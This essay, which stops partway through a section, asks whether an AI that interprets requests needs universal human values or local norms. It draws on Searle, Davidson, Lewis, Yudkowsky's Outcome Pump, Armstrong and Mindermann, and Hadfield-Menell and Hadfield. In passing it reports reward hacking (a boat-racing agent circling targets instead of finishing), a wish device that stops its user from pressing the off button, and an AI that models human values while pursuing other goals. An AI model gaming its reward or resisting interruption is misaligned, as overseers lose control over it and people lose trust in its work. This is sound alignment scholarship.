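# Local cultural norms and universal human values in the interpretation of individual requests

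## What a request leaves unsaid

When one person asks another to do something, the words cover only a small part of what the speaker wants. The listener supplies the rest, usually without noticing. Philosophers of language and contract lawyers have long studied how listeners do this. Artificial intelligence researchers now have a practical reason to study it too, because an AI system that acts on instructions has to fill the same gaps without having grown up in a family or a town. The missing part might come from values that all humans share, from the norms of the speaker's culture and circle, or from an ability to learn such norms on joining a new community.

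Even a literal request can leave many of its conditions unstated. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle imagines a restaurant customer who says "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes" and means it literally. The customer assumes, without saying so, that the meal will not be delivered to their home or office, that the steak will not be petrified or encased in concrete, and that the waiter will not stuff it into their pockets or spread it over their head. The French philosopher François Recanati points out in *The limits of expressibility* (2002), an essay on Searle's theory of language, that a steak delivered to the customer's house inside a block of concrete would not satisfy the order. These conditions are part of the order even though the customer was not hinting or speaking loosely.

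The background of a request is everything the speaker takes for granted and leaves unsaid that anyone would need in order to carry out the request as meant. Some of these things are ordinary beliefs. A person who wants a good meal at a local restaurant believes, among other things, that there are restaurants nearby and that they sell meals at certain hours and prices. But Searle argues that even a complete list of such beliefs would leave open what counts as a meal, or as eating one.

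### Why longer instructions do not close the gap

Searle gives two reasons why the customer cannot rule out every misreading by saying more. There is no limit to the number of misreadings to block, and each addition can itself be misread. If the customer adds that the steak must come to this table, on a plate and free of concrete, a steak covered in plaster or served on an upside-down plate would still fit the request.

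Recanati accepts both points and draws a third from Searle's examples, which is that the same request would mean something different if one of its background assumptions did not hold. If restaurants normally served steaks in concrete, a steak in concrete might be exactly what the customer ordered. He also sees a conflict with a principle Searle had defended in the 1960s, that speakers can in principle say whatever they can mean. Searle denied that there was any conflict. Recanati replies that examples like the steak refute the principle on its natural reading, and he seems right, because if every added clause depends on further assumptions, no instruction is complete, however long it is.

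One objection to the argument separates meaning from expectation. On this view, "cut" means the same thing however the cutting is done, and people merely expect others to cut grass one way and cake another. Someone who hears "Go cut that mountain" has understood the sentence and should answer "How do you want me to cut it?" Searle calls the objection powerful, but replies that if the sentence were merely incomplete, adding more sentences ought to bring the speaker closer to completeness, and it does not. He adds that he could not interpret most uses of "cut" without assuming that some objects are solid and that instruments can penetrate them, and that this assumption is not part of the word's literal meaning. Philosophers of language still disagree about who is right, but the waiter doesn't have to settle the question. The customer is relying on the ban on concrete whether it is part of what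 the order means or a separate habit, so the waiter has to get it right either way.

People also rely on much of the background without holding beliefs about it. Searle recalls that a visiting philosopher at Berkeley sat through seminars on the subject unconvinced until a small earthquake struck. The philosopher then realised that he had never held a belief that the ground stays still, but had simply relied on it. Searle therefore reserves the capitalised word "Background" for capacities and know-how. He denies that a competent listener normally performs a separate act of interpretation, such as a waiter considering whether to put the food in the customer's pockets and rejecting the idea.

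The same thing is common in social life. *Social Rules and the Social Background* (Schmitz, 2013) gives the examples of sensing that it is one's turn to speak or that a remark would be out of place. People usually sense these things without having a rule in mind. Schmitz criticises Searle's explanation, which uses the example of an experienced baseball player who hits the ball and runs to first base. According to Searle, the player runs out of habit, without consulting the rules even unconsciously, but the habit developed because the rules require that run. Schmitz objects that this makes such habits purely physiological and so leaves it unclear how sensing something differs from believing it. He thinks a sense of what is appropriate does represent the world, but without concepts. On either account, people with this sort of knowledge would have trouble writing it down for a newcomer or a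 programmer.

### What is common to everyone and what is local

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle divided the Background into the deep Background, which is common to all human beings, and local practices, which belong to particular cultures. He restates the division in the later book. His example is a dinner party at the Guermantes' in Proust. Parts of the description will puzzle modern readers because they don't share the household's customs, but they can be quite sure that the guests did not eat by stuffing food into their ears, and no novelist needs to mention it. Searle holds that differences in local practices make translation between languages difficult, and that the deep Background makes it possible.

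The unstated conditions of the steak order include both universal and local ones. A waiter anywhere could assume that food goes into the mouth, that people cannot chew stone or concrete, and that a steak stays where someone puts it down. The expectations of a table, a plate, a knife and fork, potatoes served with the meat, and a bill at the end are local. The rule against delivering the steak to the customer's house is also local, because a customer who said the same words over the telephone to a delivery business would expect the food to arrive there.

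Some conditions are harder to classify because they are partly universal and partly local. Cooks in parts of China bake beggar's chicken inside a clay shell, which someone cracks open when it is time to eat. Diners who order it don't object to the clay. The condition that food should not arrive in a hard casing, which seemed the most universal in Searle's list, therefore has a universal part (the diner must be able to get at the food and eat it) and a local part (which casings count as a way of serving it). Many conditions are probably mixed, and an argument about whether the background is "really" human or "really" cultural can go wrong by treating each condition as entirely one or the other.

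The deep Background also differs from a set of values, since much of it concerns how bodies and objects behave. It includes knowing how to walk and taking for granted that an axe made of butter will not chop wood. A listener could have all of that and still not know what people care about. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018), a paper on giving AI systems common sense, makes a distinction more relevant to values. It treats certain goals that all humans have from infancy as innate, such as air, water, food and safety from physical and emotional harm, and refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs". It treats property rights, social conventions, sarcasm and humour as learned over a lifetime. The innate list is short and the learned one is open-ended, but this difference shows little, since a few basic concerns might explain many particular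 conditions.

Later philosophers have kept the division but disagree about what belongs on each side. Hutto (2012), in *Exposing the background*, treats the deep part as biological, consisting of embodied capacities that are directed at the world but have no content that could be true or false. In his account of the local part, people learn to make sense of one another's actions through their society's stable narrative practices, without anyone ever stating or learning rules for taking part. If he is right, a handbook of a culture's rules would miss much of what its members use to understand each other.

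### Five layers

"Local" is an imprecise word because it can refer to a whole civilisation or a single kitchen. A listener trying to work out what someone wants can draw on at least five layers of knowledge: about humanity, the person's culture, their profession, their social circle, and the individual.

A waiter who knows only that a customer is human can conclude that the steak she orders should be edible and should not injure anyone. If the waiter also knows the culture, he will serve it on a plate with cutlery and expect her to pay afterwards. The same request can mean something different within a profession. When a cook calls across the kitchen for a steak, a colleague brings a raw one, not a finished meal with fried potatoes. A waiter who knows that a group of friends always shares food will bring extra plates without being asked. And one regular may like her steak well done but have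 stopped mentioning it years ago.

A narrower layer can cancel a condition that a broader one supplied. The cook's raw steak is not ready to eat. A food photographer who orders a steak for a shoot may not mind whether anybody could eat it, provided that it shines under the lights, but still does not want it to poison the crew. So even the conditions that look most secure, the ones that follow from human needs, are defaults that the listener relies on until something about the speaker or the setting suggests otherwise. Recognizing the photographer's exception takes knowledge of photographers, and a waiter who meets a stranger has little except the defaults to go on.

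### Acting for a principal

A principal is the person a human or AI assistant acts for. An AI has intent alignment when it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed this definition, meant it to cover only the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misread an instruction, or fail to realise that the principal would hate a side effect. Teaching it more about the principal makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

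The definition depends on the philosophical distinction between de re and de dicto readings of a phrase. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks the principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Read de re, "what the principal wants" refers to oranges, so an assistant trying to buy apples is not trying to do what the principal wants. The de dicto reading describes the aim as the assistant understands it, which is to do whatever the principal wants. The assistant has that aim but is mistaken about which fruit the principal prefers. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, under which the assistant is aligned.

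An assistant in doubt can ask. The definition covers this too, since an aligned assistant also tries to follow the principal's wishes about questions. It weighs how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the interruption would be. It can get that wrong, for example by not understanding when it is acceptable to interrupt. Households and offices differ on when interrupting is acceptable, so an assistant needs to know some of the background before it can ask about the rest.

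A waiter who served the steak in concrete, sincerely believing the customer would be pleased, would pass the same test as the apple buyer. This result is odd but consistent, and it shows how much the test depends on the meaning of "what the principal wants". Christiano grants that this phrase is even harder to define than "trying", and treats clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He also allows that the notion may stop making sense for an assistant too limited to recognise its principal or communicate with them. It is not obvious how ignorant of the background an assistant can be before it reaches that point.

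People who find the narrow definition promising hope it makes the builders' task smaller. The AI would only need to aim at what one person wants, and could learn the details as it goes, so nobody would have to capture human values in general or decide between rival moralities. Others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reply that a system without the values humans share could not interpret one person's wishes. On their view, the system needs those values to rule out serving a steak encased in concrete, so the builders would still have to capture human values in general. This reply is much weaker if local norms are sufficient. Contract lawyers already read implied terms, obligations that nobody stated, into agreements, and they often take them from the customs of a trade. If the customs of restaurants are enough to rule out the concrete, an assistant might serve its principal well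 using the norms of the principal's community, without a general account of what human beings value.

Three things could play the essential role in filling in what a request leaves unsaid. The first is shared human values, which are concerns found in nearly all people whatever their culture, such as avoiding injury to one's children. The second is local norms, the standards of acceptable conduct in a particular culture, profession or circle, which may not hold outside it. The third is normative competence, the ability to work out which conduct a community disapproves of, from how its members behave and what they punish or frown at, and to adjust accordingly. A waiter in the first week of a job abroad knows few of the local customs but may still do well by watching the other waiters.

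## The case that interpreting anyone requires shared human values

One argument for shared human values starts with a rescue that goes wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother still inside. Nobody is near enough to hear a shout, but the reader has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely.

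The Pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so a user who chooses heads and then tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Every outcome obeys the laws of physics, and if someone asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before it happens.

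The Pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The reader holds up a photograph of their mother to get the Pump to pick out her whole body. They then set the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump also has an emergency button for people who regret a wish, and makes any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely. But a burning beam crushes the reader before they can reach the button.

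### Why each added condition fails

If the user forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could also forbid crumbling walls, and waiting until the fire is out and a rescue worker can carry out her body. Each new condition prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, much as Searle's customer could never finish ruling out wrong ways to serve a steak.

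Yudkowsky traces the failure to the way people judge plans. Nobody has a stored rule against blowing up a building with their mother inside. They foresee that she would die and reject the explosion for that reason. A user who adds such rejections to the wish one by one records the judgments but not what produced them, and would need an entry for every possible course of events.

It would be better to put the reason into the wish and ask for the mother to be alive. But the reader also cares whether she has burns and whether the rescue terrifies her. A firefighter leading her out is better than a giant purple monster seizing her, though even the monster is much better than her death. The reader also has to weigh these concerns against things unrelated to her. Most people would let the family dog die to save her, though they would rather avoid it. They would not trade another person's life for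 hers, but they may be less sure if that person is a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky also asks whether saving her would be worth losing every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The conclusion depends on the claims that a user cannot know in advance which of their values will matter to the route the device takes, and that a value missing from the wish gives no protection when it matters. He accepts that a finite description would cover every judgement a person would make, but he thinks it would be long. A genie, his term for anything that grants wishes, is safe only if it uses all of the wisher's standards of judgement. The wish is then unnecessary, because the genie could do what the person ought to wish for.

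In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had expected superintelligent machines to have great trouble understanding or predicting human values. He denies that the essay makes this claim and points out that its central example is not an AI. He says the essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest full description of them. That length matters for what builders would have to get an AI to want, but it does not limit what an AI could predict.

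The note limits what the story can show about requests. The Pump fails because it is set to increase a distance, and a better understanding of the mother's family would not change that setting. So the story supports a claim about the aims of a safe helper, but leaves open how any helper works out what someone means and whether the values must be written into it. An assistant with Christiano's kind of intent alignment aims at whatever its principal wants, and it might be able to learn the details from the principal without having them built in. That depends on whether it can interpret the principal without sharing the principal's values.

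### Why people do not notice the gaps

Someone who shouts "Get my mother out!" to a neighbour doesn't add that she should be alive. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, explains this through evolution. A complex adaptation is a trait that needs many genes working together, as a wing does. A gene that helps only when another gene is present has little advantage until the other is common. If a trait needs six genes and each occurs in a tenth of the population, only one individual in a million has all six. Complex traits therefore build up one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before the next can spread. He infers that the complex machinery of the human brain, including the emotions, must be the same in nearly everyone. He allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, where selection pulls in opposite directions.

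People rely on what is universal without thinking about it. They assume that a stranger can feel joy, just as they assume that a room has oxygen. The neighbour and the person shouting have similar emotions, so plans that would horrify one don't occur to the other.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes how this habit misled some early biologists. They thought that if groups with small populations did better, individuals would evolve to breed less. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism instead, eating immature females in particular. According to Yudkowsky, the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves.

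Readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* raised several objections in the discussion below it, including that selection can preserve several variants of a trait indefinitely if each is an advantage only while it is rare, and that a gene can spread even when the gene it depends on is present in only a fifth of the population, provided it does no harm in the other four fifths. These objections cast more doubt on whether humans necessarily share the same psychological machinery than on whether they largely do. A greater difficulty for interpreting requests is that shared machinery can have very different settings. Everyone may have the capacity for pity, but people differ greatly in how much they feel and for whom, and a helper needs to know about these differences too.

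Yudkowsky also told one reader that the principle does not hold for human artefacts and ideas, because people can change many parts of a design at once. Customs are in that category, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect people everywhere to share expectations about plates, tips or visiting hours. Yet people take those expectations for granted just as easily. A diner who has always eaten with a knife and fork doesn't think to ask for them. An unnoticed gap in a request shows that speaker and listener have something in common, but they could share it with all humans or only with people in their town.

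### Making sense of a stranger

Philosophers have asked what an interpreter needs when they share no local culture with the speaker. In section 206 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in an unknown country with a strange language. He asks in what circumstances the explorer would say that the people there gave orders, understood them, obeyed them or rebelled against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to the common behaviour of mankind. Suppose one person makes a sound, a second fetches water, and the first drinks it. The explorer can take the sound for a request because people everywhere get thirsty.

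The German phrase that Wittgenstein used for this common behaviour can also mean the way of acting shared by the members of one community, and the philosopher Eike von Savigny has defended that reading. The explorer would then learn what an order is from regularities among the people of that country, and the remark would support local norms at least as much as universal values. Even on the more familiar reading, Wittgenstein is talking about behaviour, and shared behaviour such as drinking when thirsty is much less than an entire shared morality.

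Donald Davidson gives values a more explicit role in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection published after his death. He held that an interpreter can make sense of a speaker only by treating the speaker as largely rational, and in the 1984 lecture "Expressing Evaluations" he extended this view from beliefs to values. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the book, Davidson argues that what people believe, mean and value are so entangled that an interpreter has to work them all out together, adjusting each in light of the others until the speaker is mostly intelligible. The interpreter's only standard of intelligibility is their own, so on this account understanding someone presupposes shared evaluations as well as shared beliefs.

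Suppose an interpreter decides that a stranger wants above all to be cold, hungry and ignored, and then sees the stranger put on a coat, eat lunch and greet a friend. The interpreter could keep this theory by adding that the stranger believes coats make people cold, and by adding a similarly strange belief to explain each of the other actions. But each added belief makes the stranger harder to understand, and at some point it becomes more sensible to conclude that the interpreter was wrong about what the stranger wants.

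Davidson thought this was compatible with differences between cultures. He held that what is valuable or right depends on time, place and local custom, and that an interpreter has to understand these to know whether people disagree at all. Two people who seem to disagree about how to treat a guest may only be talking about different places. He thought that real disagreement about values is possible only within a framework of belief and desire that both people share. He also rejected the charge that this makes interpretation subjective, because the charge assumes there is some other notion of what a person's desires are "really" like that an interpreter could fail to capture.

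The argument does not specify which values must overlap, and it requires overlap only between an interpreter and a speaker, which is a weaker condition than a core common to all humanity. Person A might share enough values with B to understand B, and B enough with C to understand C, while A and C share fewer and understand each other poorly. Concluding that some values are universal would require further evidence about how similar people are.

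### One set of values and many life histories

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how people can share values and still want different things. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, the sounds that reach him and his whole past, and must work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer, four of which mainly concern language. The other two are the Rationalization Principle, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and the Principle of Charity.

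Charity toward Karl should allow for his different life and for the errors that anyone might make with his evidence and training. The crudest form of charity would instead give him the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis credits Davidson with the aim of finding a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's standards. To allow for Karl's different history, Lewis suggests that the same method of learning from evidence should lead from each person's history to that person's beliefs. Likewise, the same system of basic intrinsic values, V, should yield roughly each person's desires when combined with that person's beliefs.

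This can explain a good deal of cultural variation. Suppose one host hopes the guests will finish everything on their plates, and another hopes they will leave a little. Both value giving guests plenty to eat, but they want opposite things because the first believes leftovers mean the food was bad, and the second believes an empty plate means there was too little. A kitchen helper who knew only the shared value would not know how much to serve. If the helper knew only what an empty plate meant locally, they could serve the right amount, but they would not understand why it mattered or know what to do if a guest turned out to be ill.

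Lewis insists on the word "approximately" because training can change basic values as well as beliefs. In one of his examples, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. If we knew from common sense exactly how training changes people, Lewis would build that into the principle. Since we don't, he advises interpreters to leave these effects out and then not to apply the principle too strictly. This concedes a lot, because much of what a person wants from food, work or friends comes from such training.

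Adrian Piper, an American artist and philosopher, objects to the whole approach. Piper reads Lewis's interpreter as replacing Karl's desires with what the interpreter would want in Karl's place. In Piper's view, this appropriates Karl and rests on the comforting assumption that he is basically like us apart from his history. Anyone who serves strangers and expects them to be similar can mistake a foreign wish for an error and correct it. Lewis's allowance for training partly answers the objection, but it helps only an interpreter who knows what Karl's training was.

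Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, corrected the original paper in a different respect. Under the heading "Karl and others of his kind", he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically. If facts about others of Karl's kind help to determine what Karl wants, it matters a great deal whether that kind is all human beings or only his neighbours.

The principle of charity tells interpreters to start from their own values, whatever those are, and to explain differences by life history. An intelligent alien could follow the same instruction and conclude that the person it is interpreting loves whatever its own species loves. The method works well between humans because human values are in fact somewhat alike, an empirical fact that the principle takes for granted. So the argument shows that an interpreter needs roughly the right values as a starting point,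 but not that the interpreter has to live by them. An actor can work out what a miser would do with an inheritance without being a miser, and an AI might likewise interpret people using an accurate model of human values while pursuing entirely different goals.

Lewis also says that his question is how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and that the all-knowing interpreter is a way to dramatise it. He wasn't offering a method for finding out what people want. A waiter or a software assistant has far less information than that interpreter, but only has to get one request right.

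### What behaviour leaves undecided

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a limit on how far a machine can avoid these assumptions by watching people closely. The limit applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it.

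The proof divides a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is a policy, π, which states what they would do in every situation. An explanation of the person is any planner and reward function for which p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

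Even so, every reward function R is compatible with the behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. If a woman walks to a café every morning and orders tea, at least four explanations predict that behaviour. She may like tea and be sensible about getting it. She may value nothing and do this anyway. She may value making exactly these movements, whatever they lead to. Or she may want the opposite of everything she appears to want, and be so irrational that she always does the worst thing for her own aims.

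When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying p to R gives π, so any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate π and can't be much simpler than π. But the absurd explanations can be built from π with a few short operations, which makes them among the simplest available. For instance, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else needs only a description of what the person does. The explanation with everything reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs.

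The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one where those operations are short to write. The further claim, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, is a conjecture that the paper supports with informal arguments. A sensible account of someone has to include the size of each of their biases. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human rationality would have to include thousands of details like that.

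Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, has judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards, and wants to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice an onlooker could tell these motives apart by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but they add that this reasoning already assumes a great deal about what people tend to want and how they think.

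Lewis's constraints are assumptions of this sort. The Rationalization Principle excludes the tea drinker who always defeats her own aims, but not the one who values her exact movements, since she is getting everything she wants. It takes something like charity to rule her out on the grounds that nobody wants that. Lewis said that if anyone proved that two quite different interpretations could fit all his constraints perfectly, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion. They start from the fact that people constantly judge what others want and where they are being foolish, and that these judgements often agree. Observation and simplicity can't produce that agreement, so people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

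This is the section's best evidence that an interpreter must bring evaluative assumptions to the task, but it supports universal values less than it may seem to. The same paper cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which basic intuitions about rationality varied between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any account of what a person wants will also reflect the cultural background of whoever wrote it. Some of the assumptions people use to understand each other are therefore local. The paper closes with the hope that a machine given a few minimal assumptions and enough data could infer the rest, so it does not suggest that an interpreter needs all human values in advance.

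### From some values to all of them

Interpretation therefore requires some values, but Yudkowsky concludes that it requires all of them, on the grounds that nobody can predict which values a task will involve. When someone sends an assistant out for milk, Yudkowsky's point about lists holds up well, since no set of written conditions would exclude every bad way of getting it. The assistant also needs to know some of what people care about, such as not being robbed or run over. And the errand could in principle involve almost any value, because the shopkeeper might collapse or a lost child might ask for help.

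But these are rare events, and an assistant that meets one can phone to ask. The few usual ways to buy milk are all fairly harmless, so an assistant that keeps to them doesn't need a complete morality. The Pump has no usual methods. It will take any route to the outcome that physics makes likely enough, and it will act to prevent the user from stopping it. Yudkowsky's examples get worse as the genie gets stronger, from a gas explosion to a nuclear weapon to flinging the mother's body out of the Solar System. The need for a complete morality grows with the number of routes a helper can find and take, and with how hard the helper is to interrupt.

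In 2021, Armstrong defended the stronger conclusion for very powerful AI, against researchers who hope to make an AI safe in general first and add human values later. A standard test case is an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. Armstrong argues that such an AI cannot avoid affecting the world, and that its effects can be judged large or dangerous only by human values. People hardly care that an action changes next month's weather or which couples meet, though the physical differences are enormous. If the AI measured its impact by the mass it moved, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial next to a slight shift in the planets' orbits. Every choice it makes is a trade-off between effects, so Armstrong thinks it needs a good grasp of human values from the start.

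One of the researchers who replied in the discussion that followed accepted that a safe AI will contain some information about human values, but called this a weak conclusion because the language models of the time already contained plenty. The critic thought that an AI could do what a well-motivated personal assistant would do, and that situations where it failed for lack of some obscure value would be unlikely or unimportant, or the AI could deal with them by asking.

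Another researcher raised harder cases with this critic. In one, an AI has to decide whether to pass on a friend's persuasive moral argument when a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. In another, someone threatens to create vast numbers of suffering simulated people unless the principal hands over their wealth. The critic thought most of these cases did not involve a failure to know what the principal values. But the critic conceded that people who are unsure of their own values are easier to threaten, and that full knowledge of human values would give some protection that good intentions alone would not.

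Another commenter denied that people are indifferent to chaotic effects on the weather, arguing that people leave these effects to luck only because they cannot control them. If people could steer a hurricane away from a city, they would care a great deal. An AI that could predict these effects might find that running a fan for a few minutes would knock an apple off a table and also send a hurricane somewhere new. Switching on a fan raises no moral question for a person, but it would for an AI with that power. Armstrong answered that people would still be indifferent to many changes, such as the same weather arriving six days later. That is probably true, but the AI would have to know which changes those were.

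Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even a powerful AI's scruples need not be especially human in their concepts or drives, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has an opportunity to go rogue. Carlsmith admits that an AI with long-term goals might still look for the nearest plan that its scruples fail to exclude. The Pump moved from the explosion to the window in this way.

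The most detailed alternative to Armstrong's view came from a researcher who compared two instructions that a woman called Alice might give to an assistant. She could ask it to work out everything she values and push the world as far as possible in that direction, in which case any mistake about her values could be disastrous. Or she could ask it to be as helpful as it can while taking great care to avoid anything she would find terrible, and to do nothing when in doubt. An assistant given the second instruction could watch how people behave, infer what they widely regard as uncontroversial and compatible with prevailing norms, and stay within those limits. More complicated norms would take longer to learn, but it would be no harder to give the assistant the aim of following them.

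Armstrong was not persuaded, because he thought an AI that could tell which trade-offs were acceptable in making Alice a cup of tea would already know most of her preferences. That seems too strong for tea, which people safely make for strangers every day. His argument is stronger in another case he put to the same researcher, in which an AI knows that its actions will decide which of two new AI designs comes into use, and that either design will take the world into unfamiliar territory. No community has norms for that choice. The researcher answered that the AI should treat both options as unacceptable, do nothing, and return the decision to people, who would be responsible for keeping it out of situations where doing nothing is dangerous.

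## The case that the norms of a person's community are enough

An assistant may not need a theory of human values if it knows what its principal's community would object to and stays within those limits. Lawyers and economists worked out a version of this idea for human employees decades before anyone applied it to AI, because employers, like people who instruct machines, cannot write down everything a job involves.

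*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two cases in detail. In economic theory, the ideal agreement is a complete contingent contract, which states what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one in practice. People fail to foresee events, decide that a clause isn't worth the cost of drafting, or leave out matters that a court could not verify. Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. If a buyer promises $200 for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday, neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

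The reward function a programmer gives an AI system has gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle a group of targets for points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes as routine and largely unavoidable. They therefore ask what fills the gaps when one person works for another.

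### The boxes and the vase

Their main example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward. When it starts work, a vase of water is in its path. The reward function doesn't include vases, so the robot ignores the vase and knocks it over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replace the robot with a woman whose contract has the same content. It pays her for each box she moves and doesn't mention vases, because there was no vase in the room when she was hired. When one later stands in her path, she walks round it. They say she does this because her contract includes implied terms as well as the express agreement, and one of these terms penalizes breaking the vase. Her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, and other employers might hear about it. She might also feel guilty or incompetent.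 The community supplies this term through its courts, its customs and its members' readiness to disapprove.

Implied terms protect the worker too. If her employer locks her out of the building, she has no duty to finish the job. Both of them can predict how other people would fill the gaps in their agreement, so they are willing to enter it even though they know it is incomplete. Two people who had always lived alone on a desert island would not have this help.

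Yudkowsky would say that the worker and her employer have similar minds, so smashing the vase never occurs to her as an acceptable plan. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think she avoids it because she can tell how the community would respond. Both explanations predict that she will walk round an ordinary vase in an ordinary room, so the variations that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go on to describe are more informative.

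Suppose a worker is hired to move boxes by a deadline and can't finish in time without knocking over a vase. The right choice depends on whose boxes they are. A family moving house would probably rather wait an hour, but a theatre manager who needs the stage clear before the curtain rises might rather lose the vase. No general rule about whether punctuality matters more than property would suit both, but a worker who knew the trade would know which to put first in each case.

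Or suppose the boxes contain medical equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and nobody cares about the vase. A robot that had learned never to break things would do harm. So would one that followed the more general policy of disturbing its surroundings as little as possible, which Amodei and his colleagues had considered as a remedy. This variation is awkward for anyone who thinks that local norms are enough, because almost any community would put injured people ahead of a vase. A worker who knew nothing of the local customs could get this case right by caring whether the patients lived.

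In the last variation the vase is sacred, and the people who need the treatment believe that knocking it over will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. An outsider who reasoned only from the value of saving lives would break it and horrify the patients. The right action can therefore depend heavily on where the worker is, and the worker needs to know the local belief to act well. The example also fits Lewis's picture of people who share basic values but want different things because their beliefs differ, since these patients want to recover as much as patients anywhere else.

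Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI to have normative competence, the ability to read a community's norms. Such an AI could predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are, and would count that as a reason against those actions. They do not want builders to write any particular community's norms into the AI. They consider that as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary so much and depend so heavily on context.

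They also separate this task from learning what individuals prefer. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a lasting pattern in a group's behaviour, and many preferences result from norms. The worker may seem to prefer an unbroken vase when she is really anticipating what people would say. An AI that learned only from her choices in the office might conclude that she likes vases, and would then make the wrong prediction about the trauma patients.

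### How conduct becomes inappropriate

The vase example assumes that a community has norms and enforces them. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, try to explain what norms consist of and how they guide people.

Their theory starts with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a convention, a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because others have done the same before. English speakers answer the telephone with "hello", though another word would work as well. A woodworker who copies a joint because it keeps the chair steady is not following a convention in this sense, since the joint would be worth copying even if nobody else used it.

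Leibo and colleagues make this precise by imagining a change to someone's memory. Let m be everything a person remembers, and let m′ be the same memories with every "hello" replaced by "duck duck duck". The person is sensitive to the convention if two things hold when the phone rings:

P(hello | m′) < P(hello | m)

P(hello | m′) < P(duck duck duck | m′)

The first line means the edited memories make the person less likely to say "hello". The second means that, with those memories, "duck duck duck" is now the more likely greeting.

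The other part of the theory is the sanction, any response that shows disapproval of conduct or penalizes it, from a frown to exclusion. (Leibo and colleagues also count signs of approval.) A sanction can work without reaching its target. When friends complain to each other about a president's conduct, they learn what their circle expects of presidents, even though the president doesn't hear them. Communities also differ in which responses count as sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, failed to understand repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to give stronger ones.

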